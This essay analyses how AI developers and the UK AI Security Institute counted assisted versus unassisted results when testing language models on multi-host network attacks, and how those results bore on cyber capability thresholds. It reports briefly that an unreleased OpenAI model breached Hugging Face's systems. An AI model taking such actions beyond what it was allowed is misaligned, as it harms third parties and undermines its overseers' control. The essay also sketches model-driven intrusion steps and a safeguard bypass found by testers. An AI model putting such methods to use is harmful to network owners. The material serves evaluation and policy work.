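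### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, describes two kinds of multi-host test. In the first, the model had ordinary command-line tools and faced four puzzles, each spread over several machines. It solved none of them and struggled to link one step to the next. In the second, mentioned earlier, the model used Incalmo and took all the target data in two of three ranges, with five attempts at each. The standard for success was stricter than in Singer and colleagues' headline comparison, where a single file could be enough.

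The model's own summary of the hardest range describes a fairly long attack, in which the model broke into several web servers and found passwords there for employees' computers. It gained administrator rights on some of those computers, and one of them held the passwords for every database server.

Anthropic called tests on networks "key indicators for catastrophic risk", but it discounted these successes because Incalmo didn't yet generalise, and saw them instead as "foreshadowing" what models might soon do. That was reasonable for February 2025. But the judgement depended on Incalmo's limits, so it could become outdated without any change in the model, and Anthropic would have had to check it again for each later release.

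The assisted result also had little weight in Anthropic's formal criteria for further testing. Anthropic planned to run its hardest cyber tests if a model solved medium-difficulty puzzles in at least three categories: networks, breaking into remote software, and any other. The Incalmo ranges were a separate category, so solving them could only help meet the last requirement. Experts could also trigger the hardest tests if they judged that the model greatly strengthened unsophisticated attackers. Neither condition was met, and Anthropic released the model without running those tests.

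The same successes still counted towards the headline score. Anthropic reported that the model solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones, and the categories add up to those totals only with the three Incalmo ranges included. Without them, the score would be 12 of 22 and 3 of 11. The difference is small, but readers can't tell from the totals that expert-built software contributed to two of the successes.

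### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models it released together in May 2025 describes Incalmo as an "expert-distilled harness" and again lists tests with it among the key indicators for catastrophic risk. According to the card, success on these ranges shows that a model can direct a whole attack. That ability, combined with strong technical skills, could mean that the model would help both novices and experts considerably.

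The published result is very brief for such an important test. With Incalmo, Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three ranges. The older model had already taken all the data from two of them, so Opus 4 must have improved there in some other way, perhaps by succeeding more often. It is unclear whether Opus 4 took all the data from the third. Anthropic did not test Sonnet 4 with Incalmo. In research published six months later, that model succeeded with Incalmo on 37 of 40 networks.

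Opus 4 solved two of the four network puzzles without Incalmo, and Sonnet 4 solved one. Anthropic's summary uses these results and leaves out the Incalmo ranges. It mentions the first "(non-assisted)" network success by a Claude model and concludes that neither model showed catastrophically risky cyber capabilities. The section on the Incalmo ranges doesn't repeat February's argument that Incalmo didn't generalise, so readers have to guess why a better result on a key indicator didn't change the conclusion.

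One possible reason is that Opus 4 had trouble keeping to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles, according to Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), a short note on tests by the security company Pattern Labs. Incalmo leaves the planning to the model, so it would not fully make up for this weakness. The 37 successes suggest that the weakness mattered little on undefended test networks, but it might matter more on a real network that someone is defending.

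### Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Incalmo

In September 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on more networks but stopped using the software, citing "the increase in model capability". The model instead had a shell on a Kali Linux machine. The card's section on these tests is called "Incalmo cyber ranges", but the name refers only to where the networks came from.

At least one of the Claude models in the comparison obtained a critical asset on four of the nine ranges, and no model obtained anything on the other five. Anthropic took the five failures as a sign of a "critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish, "significantly reducing the risk of catastrophic harm the model poses".

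Older models with Incalmo had almost certainly already beaten most of those five networks. The card refers readers to the research paper for descriptions of the ranges. The version with the title that the card cites, *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), describes ten networks. Enterprise B, the 40-machine office network, was the only one that no model with Incalmo had beaten.

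Anthropic doesn't name the five ranges on which Sonnet 4.5 failed. If its nine ranges came from those ten networks, as the reference to the paper suggests, at most one of the five can be Enterprise B. In that case, older models had obtained at least one critical asset on at least four of the five. Both results used the same measure, although different older models may have succeeded on different networks.

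The later results for Sonnet 4 allow a similar calculation for a single model. With Incalmo, it failed on only three of 40 networks, ten of which were designed by hand. If these were the same ten as before, Sonnet 4 succeeded on at least two of the five ranges in question, even if all three failures were among those five.

### Did the failures show that the model was safer?

Anthropic drew two conclusions from the five ranges, one about what the model could do and the other about risk. There is good evidence for the first if it covers only what the model could do through a shell. The model failed all 25 attempts, five on each range. A model that succeeded 11% of the time would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 25.

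The conclusion about risk also assumes that attackers would have only a shell or something not much better. Anthropic didn't defend this assumption in the card, and its reason for dropping Incalmo, the increase in capability, doesn't support it. That increase explains why shell tests had become worth running, since earlier models had scored close to zero on them, but not why Anthropic left Incalmo out on the ranges where the shell still wasn't enough, which is where a test with it would have been most informative.

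Cost and time are unlikely to have been the obstacle. Five attempts on each of the five ranges would have cost $375 and taken about 31 hours, even at the highest cost and longest running time that Singer and colleagues give for a single trial.

When a model relies on Incalmo for its exploits, the attack as a whole is still automated, because no person has to work between the two. It could be argued in Anthropic's defence that the card refers to "mostly-autonomous" operations, and the model isn't conducting the operation by itself. That is true of the model, but one of the dangers Anthropic was watching for was that groups with few resources would carry out more high-consequence attacks, which it thought would require "substantial automation of most parts" of an attack. The effect on the victim is the same whether a language model or ordinary code automates those parts.

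The gap is even less reassuring for another danger in the same card, that a model might help the most sophisticated groups, including states. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might need to contribute only a smaller share of such an attack. These groups can supply the rest themselves, and one was already doing so with Claude that same month.

Anthropic could have given a better defence by repeating its February argument that success with Incalmo showed little about other networks. That is a good reason not to be alarmed by an assisted success, but it doesn't make an unassisted failure reassuring, because the danger depends partly on what an attacker can do with software that suits the target. Across the two cards, an assisted success could hardly have raised the estimated risk, since Anthropic discounted it in February and did not look for it in September.

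Anthropic's overall verdict on Sonnet 4.5 may still have been right. It concluded that current models could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyberattacks. The five ranges supported this conclusion less than Anthropic suggested, but Anthropic also had other evidence. The model scored close to zero on expert-level puzzles developed with Irregular, and experts who tried to use it for attacks doubted that it could conduct advanced operations. Incalmo wouldn't have helped much with the puzzles or advanced operations, since it can only exploit flaws that its developers have already programmed it to exploit.

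After describing the gap, Anthropic warned that it might close soon. It said the results showed that "specialized task harnesses become less necessary as the base model improves", so attacks might become possible sooner and against a wider range of targets. If that is right, assisted results are useful for forecasting what later models will do without help. On the Equifax-style network, for example, Sonnet 3.5 needed Incalmo, but Sonnet 4.5 sometimes succeeded with only a shell. Testing Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo on the five remaining ranges might have shown which ones a later model would complete without it.

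In a later comparison of its models, Anthropic described the same failures as a lack of meaningful progress "without the specialized toolkit". This description is better than "critical gap" because it includes the condition under which the model failed. But neither document gives a result for Sonnet 4.5 with the toolkit.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, still describes tests with a cyber harness as key indicators for catastrophic risk, but no such test appears in its list of evaluations or its results.

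The sentence may be left over from an earlier card. In the same section, Anthropic credits Opus 4.5 with "the first successful solve of a (non-assisted) network challenge by a Claude model", the same words it had used for the models it released in May. Opus 4.5 can't have been first if Opus 4 had already done it. The other sentence is therefore not good evidence that Anthropic ran tests with Incalmo and kept the results private, or that it still gave them much weight.

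Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes asking 18 of its technical staff to assess how well Opus 4.5 did their research work. Most said they would rather lose access to the new model than to Claude Code, the scaffold through which they used it. Anthropic concluded that their productivity gains came from the combination of the two, with the scaffold "being the most important contributing factor". It also thought that very effective scaffolding might bring models fairly close to its threshold for automating AI research. The card's cyber evaluations contain no comparable discussion, although the Incalmo research had found a similar pattern for network attacks.

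The difference may be partly because less depended on the cyber verdict. Anthropic's policy at the time had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so a cyber result, assisted or not, could not automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could be catastrophic by the policy's definition, which was hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. No past attack had been that destructive.

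In 2026 the unassisted tests started to become too easy. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on that model's card, reports that the model saturated Anthropic's cyber risk evaluations, meaning it scored too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal much about its limits. Anthropic organised Claude Sonnet 4.6's cyber results under five kinds of puzzle, including network puzzles, and the public benchmark Cybench, with no separate heading for ranges or for tests with a harness.

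Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported Claude Opus 4.8's cyber evaluations separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations, which covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour.

In a later 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says they have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The tests named in its summary are ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. They involve finding and exploiting software flaws, roughly the work that Incalmo used to do for the model.

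The emphasis had therefore almost reversed since early 2025, when the tests with Incalmo mainly measured planning. Exploit benchmarks measure whether a model can handle the exploits, usually without requiring it to find a way through dozens of machines. A high score makes an abstraction layer seem less necessary, but the model still needs to be tested on a whole attack.

### OpenAI's three levels of help

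In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code for its users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests of the model in two simulated environments, each with three levels of help:

- At the lowest level, the model received only the goal and a key for logging in to its starting machine.
- With hints, it also received a rough plan for reaching the goal.
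- With solver code, it received part of a program that solves the scenario.

The harder scenario imitated a small online shop. The attacker started from a Linux machine and had to get into the server that builds and updates the shop's software, use what it found there to get into the web server, and then reach sensitive information in cloud storage. In the other scenario, which involved only two machines, the attacker had to find a weak password, move to the second machine and gain higher permissions there. OpenAI considered this scenario closer to a puzzle than to a realistic network.

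OpenAI ran the same tests on two of its earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. None of the three models solved either scenario at the lowest level or with hints, but all three solved both "with high accuracy" when given solver code. OpenAI also scored this last level more strictly, measuring success by single attempts, while at the other two levels it would have counted one success in twelve attempts as a solve.

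OpenAI ran the online shop 30 times at each level, so the failures don't entirely rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeded in slightly under 10% of attempts would have about a 5% chance of failing all 30 and about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve. An attacker who could make a dozen attempts might find such a model quite useful.

But OpenAI also recorded how far each model got, and those records make a success rate near 10% seem unlikely. Without help, the models found the two servers in the online shop but rarely got further. With hints, they reliably found the login page and a working username and password, but they still could not find a way to run their own commands on the web server, which left them well short of the goal.

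A hint gives the model part of the attack plan and leaves it to do the technical work, while Incalmo does the technical work and leaves the planning to the model. Models failed with a plan in OpenAI's tests and often succeeded without one in the Incalmo research. This suggests that the technical work was the bigger obstacle in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the networks and models were different.

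Success with solver code is harder to interpret. The code was part of a solution to one scenario, so a model could presumably do well by completing and running it, without understanding how to attack any other network. This help is much more specific than Incalmo's. A model that succeeds with solver code but fails with hints might do well or badly with a general abstraction layer, and OpenAI had no level of help in between that would have shown which.

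OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent's cyber results were comparable to o3's and "likewise below our High capability threshold", but it didn't say which level of help it based this conclusion on. It probably used the lower two levels and treated the solver code as a way to find out how much help the models needed. OpenAI says it chose the three configurations partly to find this out.

The comparison with o3 doesn't settle the question, because the scenarios were either too hard or too easy to separate the models. All three failed both without help and with hints, and all three did very well with solver code. The limited evidence that the models were similar came from their partial progress and from more than 100 hacking puzzles. As with gpt-oss, the comparison is also only as reliable as the earlier verdict on o3.

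### What each verdict rested on

| Model | Published result with help | What the cyber verdict rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All target data in 2 of 3 ranges, with Incalmo | Limited success on medium-difficulty tasks, nearly all unassisted; Incalmo successes discounted |
| Claude Opus 4 | "Generally higher" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Incalmo | Unassisted puzzles |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not tested with Incalmo | Unassisted puzzles |
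| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | Unassisted failure on 5 of 9 ranges, expert-level puzzles and experts' impressions |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | Unassisted puzzles |
| ChatGPT agent | Both scenarios solved with solver code | Similarity to o3; level of help not specified |

None of these successes with help led the developer to a more serious cyber verdict. Both companies were more cautious about biological weapons. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for helping people make such weapons. OpenAI also released ChatGPT agent with stronger safeguards, despite lacking "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, which can partly explain why it treated the two risks differently. OpenAI had one, so it would need another explanation,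 such as that its solver code gave away too much of the answer for the model's success to be evidence of danger.

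## Do newer models still need the added software?

Newer models can sometimes attack the Equifax-style network without Incalmo. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed all five trials there with a shell. Sonnet 4.5, released a little over a year later, succeeded in two of five, and Anthropic reports that it could take all of the simulated personal data. But it made no progress on five of the nine networks in that set.

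Anthropic's annotated record of a successful run shows Sonnet 4.5 doing technical work that the Incalmo toolkit had done for Sonnet 3.5. The model scanned a web server in about two minutes and recognised the application running on it. It recalled the 2017 flaw without looking it up and wrote a working exploit. It then found login keys on the server and used the server to reach databases that it couldn't contact directly.

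Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning for the attack but lacked the technical knowledge. The success with Incalmo supports this, but the log of a failed shell run from 2 November 2024 also shows a more mundane problem. The model spent its first minutes investigating a program on its own machine that seemed to belong to Splunk, a monitoring product, and so might hold valuable data. The program was probably part of the experimenters' own control software, since it reported to another server under the group name "red", the usual label for the attacking side in an exercise. A better description of the starting machine might have prevented this detour, though it probably wouldn't have made all five trials succeed.

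The Equifax flaw is also about the easiest test of technical knowledge a tester could choose, because people have written so much about it since 2017. Other networks in the set remained hard for longer. Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, captured fewer than half the flags on eight of them when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran it without Incalmo.

### The British institute's ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many more models on its own ranges. The best known, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to gain full control of it. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI describes no abstraction layer, so these results are unassisted. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

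*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of only 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

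In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher figures for both models. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, the range with industrial equipment. In July, Claude Opus 5 did better still on The Last Ones, according to results AISI shared with Anthropic.

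| Model and date of result | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | Not finished |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 8 of 10 | Not finished |

With only ten attempts per model, small differences in this table mean little. Two equally good models would quite often score 3 and 6. But the rise from no complete attacks in February to 8 of 10 in July is much too large to be luck.

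Nobody defends these two ranges, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI built harder ones. Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but adds antivirus software on every machine. Its machines also reject unsigned traffic, so an attacker can't tamper with messages in transit. No model had finished it by July, though Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted attack route. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

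The models started from a Kali machine without a user account on the network, and AISI told them only what to achieve. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The distinction between assisted and unassisted results therefore matters less for the strongest models, because a model that can write and repair tools during an attack can supply some of an abstraction layer's code itself. AISI still expects that better scaffolding or a human guide could improve results, so added software may make these models faster or more reliable even when they can succeed without it.

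A mistake in the router's settings made Zero Energy less secure than AISI intended. The models could pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which removed part of the difficulty of a multi-host attack. AISI had also switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.

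CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks by Irregular, includes simulated employees and defences that respond. When Anthropic ran nine of the challenges, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 47.0% of the time, Opus 5 33.7% and the smaller Sonnet 5 only 3.3%. These results show that a cheaper model from the same company and period could be far behind. They are from July or earlier, so they don't show how the newest models would do.

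### What a larger budget buys

AISI found that performance on its ranges rises log-linearly with inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. If *S* is the average number of steps completed and *T* is the number of tokens, the relationship is roughly

*S* = *a* + *b* log₂ *T*

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the range. Every doubling of the budget adds about *b* steps, so each further step costs more than the one before. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

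Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added a little under two steps. At that rate, the model would need nearly 400 times as many tokens to average all 32 steps. One of its 100-million-token runs cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so the larger attempt would cost about $32,000. Nobody has shown that the trend continues that far, and the later steps may be harder. Mythos Preview finished the range on the same budget two months after Opus 4.6 came out, so using a better model helped more than any plausible increase in tokens would have.

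A model can still fail because its token budget is too small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time it would take a skilled person. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off long tasks first, such as attacks across many machines.

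Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million made the past year's progress trend about 60% steeper. Lyptus Research found a similar effect, according to The Decoder. With a limit of 2 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take people 3.1 hours. With 10 million, it could handle tasks that take them 10.5 hours.

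Some of the shell failures in the original Incalmo comparison might have been successes with more time. Singer and colleagues stopped each trial after 75 minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. More time is unlikely to have helped Sonnet 3.5, which stopped on its own before the limit, and models of its generation generally stopped improving early. It could more plausibly have helped Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic kept a similar limit, longer runs on the five unbeaten networks might have produced some successes.

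### Is a large budget a form of help?

A budget of 100 million tokens is like an abstraction layer in that testers choose it and it raises the score. Using it well also takes some software. For its long runs on shorter tasks, AISI gave models a compaction tool, which lets a model keep track of more of its history than fits in its working memory. AISI acknowledges in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

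A result with 100 million tokens and a shell should still count as unassisted, with the budget stated as one of its conditions, because a larger token budget adds no knowledge of how to attack a network. Incalmo's code includes experts' choices about which exploit to use and in what order to run the steps, whereas a model with a larger budget has to make those choices itself. The person who pays for the budget also needs no technical skill.

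Irregular's proposed measure, cost per success, is a convenient way to show which attackers could afford to use a model. It is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy at a median cost of $168, which most attackers could afford. GPT-6 Astra's median was $429. If each success cost $32,000, a model could still be judged "capable", but far fewer attackers could afford to use it.

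The success of a long attack depends on the network's defenders as well as the price. A model that uses 100 million tokens on trial and error may generate a lot of suspicious activity, and a company with alert defenders could cut it off early. The Last Ones has no defenders, which may help the model more than the tokens do. Attackers sometimes go unnoticed on real networks too, as they did at Equifax for 76 days.

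A developer also has a chance to notice a long run on its closed model, because the run passes through its servers. That chance doesn't exist when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Does an assisted success give early warning?

Singer and colleagues first published their successes with Incalmo in January 2025. Sonnet 4.5 partly succeeded without it in September 2025, about eight months later. If this interval were typical, a developer could use an assisted success to estimate when to expect an unassisted one.

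The length of the interval depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. Counting from November 2024, when the log of Sonnet 3.5's failed run shows the experiments were already under way, makes it nearly 11 months. With the original start date, the interval shrinks to about four months if it ends in May 2025, when a Claude model first solved one of Anthropic's smaller network puzzles without help, and grows to 15 if it ends in April 2026, with the first complete attack on The Last Ones.

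The eight-month interval also applies only to the networks that were beaten early. Older models with Incalmo had almost certainly beaten most of the five networks that Sonnet 4.5 still failed to beat. The interval was therefore longer than eight months for about half of the networks, and nobody has published when it ended.

It is unclear whether success with Incalmo predicted later success without it. Models improved at almost every kind of hacking during this period, so someone who ignored the Incalmo results and simply expected improvement would also have been right. To show that the results had predictive value, researchers would need to find that the networks models had successfully attacked with the software were later successfully attacked without it sooner than the other networks were. The early Incalmo study can't show this, because models with the toolkit took something from nine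 of its ten networks, leaving only one for comparison.

AISI has not published assisted results for its ranges, so they don't provide a second interval. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the GPT-6 models succeeded every time. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol with an abstraction layer might have shown beforehand that models were close to completing the range without one.

Even a reliable interval would probably shrink as progress speeds up. On its shorter hacking tests, AISI tracks the length of task, measured in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, eight months of progress is about 1.7 doublings, which would take about five months if the length doubled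 every three months.

A model's success with the added software is therefore a good reason to test the next model without it within a few months. It is not enough evidence to plan on having eight months before a model can succeed without the software.

### Small, cheap and open-weight models

The added software matters most for models that still fail without it, many of which are open-weight. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

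GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. In July, just before the Chinese company Moonshot was due to release the parameters of its Kimi K3 model, Kimi K3 did better in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average and finished one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

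Kimi K3's one success came about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. Its average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether we measure an open model's best run or its typical run. An attacker who can make many attempts will care more about the best run.

An abstraction layer could close the gap between open and closed models faster than better models would. If Incalmo's benefit on the Equifax-style network was equivalent to about eight months of model progress, an open model that trails by six or seven months could, with a similar layer, roughly match the best closed model without one. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single interval, and a layer may help less if the model already knows the exploits. It also conflicts with a 2025 result, in which Singer and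 colleagues got no meaningful results from open-weight models with Incalmo, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are much stronger than the open models available then.

There seems to be no published test of either model with an abstraction layer on a network of dozens of machines. The closest evidence comes from tests on smaller targets. In Fan and colleagues' tests, an automatically rewritten scaffold more than doubled the success rate of the open model Qwen3-235B. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that added software also upset a ranking of AI models by the American consulting firm Booz Allen. The Next Web cautions that an unverified figure in the firm's report supports something the firm sells. Booz Allen calls for a national programme to test open-weight models under realistic conditions.

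AISI can't tell from the record of GLM-5.2's attempts whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't keep a long plan together. An assisted test would answer this question, because an abstraction layer would take over most of the technical work. If GLM-5.2 then got past step 11, the obstacle was probably technical, and attackers could remove it with software. If it still stalled, attackers would need a better model.

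Technical skill may be becoming less of an obstacle for open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Incalmo's exploit library similarly supplied exploits for known flaws, but people had to write or collect them in advance.

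Low prices also let attackers try many times. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time. Repeated attempts wouldn't help if the model always got stuck at the same step, but a layer could help it get past that step.

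A model can also get help from another model. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model built on the progress a different model had made against the same target, which saved time and money. An attacker could use a cheap model and pay for a strong one only at the steps where the cheap one gets stuck.

Instead of using an open model, attackers can try to get around the safeguards on a stronger closed one. AISI's expert testers found a single method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. A developer can keep fixing a closed model's safeguards in this way after release. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the testers from using the model to develop exploits or attack the range.

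## Which result should decide whether a threshold is crossed?

A developer may find that its model fails to attack a network through a shell but succeeds through an abstraction layer. If its policy calls for stronger safeguards above a capability threshold, the developer has to decide which result to compare with the threshold. Most published thresholds allow the assisted result to count, though none mentions abstraction layers.

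### What the thresholds require

OpenAI has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI counts a model as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

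It is unclear whether a model automates an attack when Incalmo carries out the break-ins, because the model does only the planning and ordinary code does the rest. Under OpenAI's wording, the answer depends on whether automating the planning removes a bottleneck. It does if attackers previously needed a skilled person to direct the software, but not if a short script could direct it just as well.

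AI Lab Watch finds the High threshold vague and worries about the word "automating", because AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) partly meets this objection with a later description that includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model that plans an attack while other software breaks in could well be assisting in this sense, but a test on an undefended network doesn't measure stealth.

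A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. One is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". The other is for a model to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. A model that uses an abstraction layer can still work without human intervention, at least once the attack has begun, though one could argue that people intervened earlier by writing the layer's exploits. Incalmo's results fall short of Critical under either reading, because it exploits known flaws and its test networks weren't well protected.

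Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, bases its cyber threshold on uplift, the extra help an attacker gets. A model reaches the threshold if its help with high-impact attacks adds to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. An assisted success can count as uplift, but only to the extent that it exceeds what attackers could do with the same software and no language model. In the Perry experiments, scripted attackers completed whole attacks on similar networks, which suggests that attackers could do much of this without a language model.

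Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when it published its verdict on Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its main policy still had none in July 2026, when the thresholds Anthropic listed concerned chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic does sort models into tiers for cyber offence in its separate compliance framework. It also restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive work because of the model's cyber abilities, although its main policy didn't require this.

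Meta's thresholds depend on outcomes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one of them is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. Under this wording, it hardly matters whether the model or the added software carries out the technical steps.

| Threshold | Key wording | Would success with an abstraction layer count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025 framework) | "removes existing bottlenecks", "automating" | Yes, if planning was a bottleneck |
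| OpenAI, High (December 2025 description) | "meaningfully assist" | Yes, if the attack was complex and stealthy |
| OpenAI, Critical | "without human intervention" | Probably, if the flaws or the strategy were new |
| Google, cyber uplift | Added harm compared with no generative AI | Yes, minus what a script could do |
| Meta, network compromise | "Automated end-to-end compromise" | Yes, if the network was well protected |
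| Anthropic, main policy | No formal cyber threshold | Nothing to compare it with |

The published Incalmo results would probably not cross any of these thresholds, mainly because the networks were too easy. If an assisted model succeeded on a well-protected network, a developer that wanted to disregard the result would need a different reason, and the thresholds' wording rarely provides one.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

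OpenAI has sometimes acted before it knew whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training, and planned further tests with government agencies and safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

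OpenAI took some of its other measures that summer because a different unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Its expanded monitoring also took substantial computing power, which it estimated at about 20% of what the monitored models used.

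On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

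OpenAI said that Astra could do such things "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. This confirms that a result can count when the model used tools, but leaves open how much of the work the tools may do. That question mattered little for Astra, which found the flaws and wrote the exploits itself, but would matter much more for a model that relied on a library of ready-made exploits.

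OpenAI released Astra despite the verdict. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

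### Acting before the question is settled

OpenAI's August decision was a precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as dangerous because it cannot show that the model is safe. The company had earlier taken a similar approach to the High level. In December 2025, after its models' scores on hacking puzzles rose from 27% to 76% in about three months, it began planning as though every new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it "treated as High".

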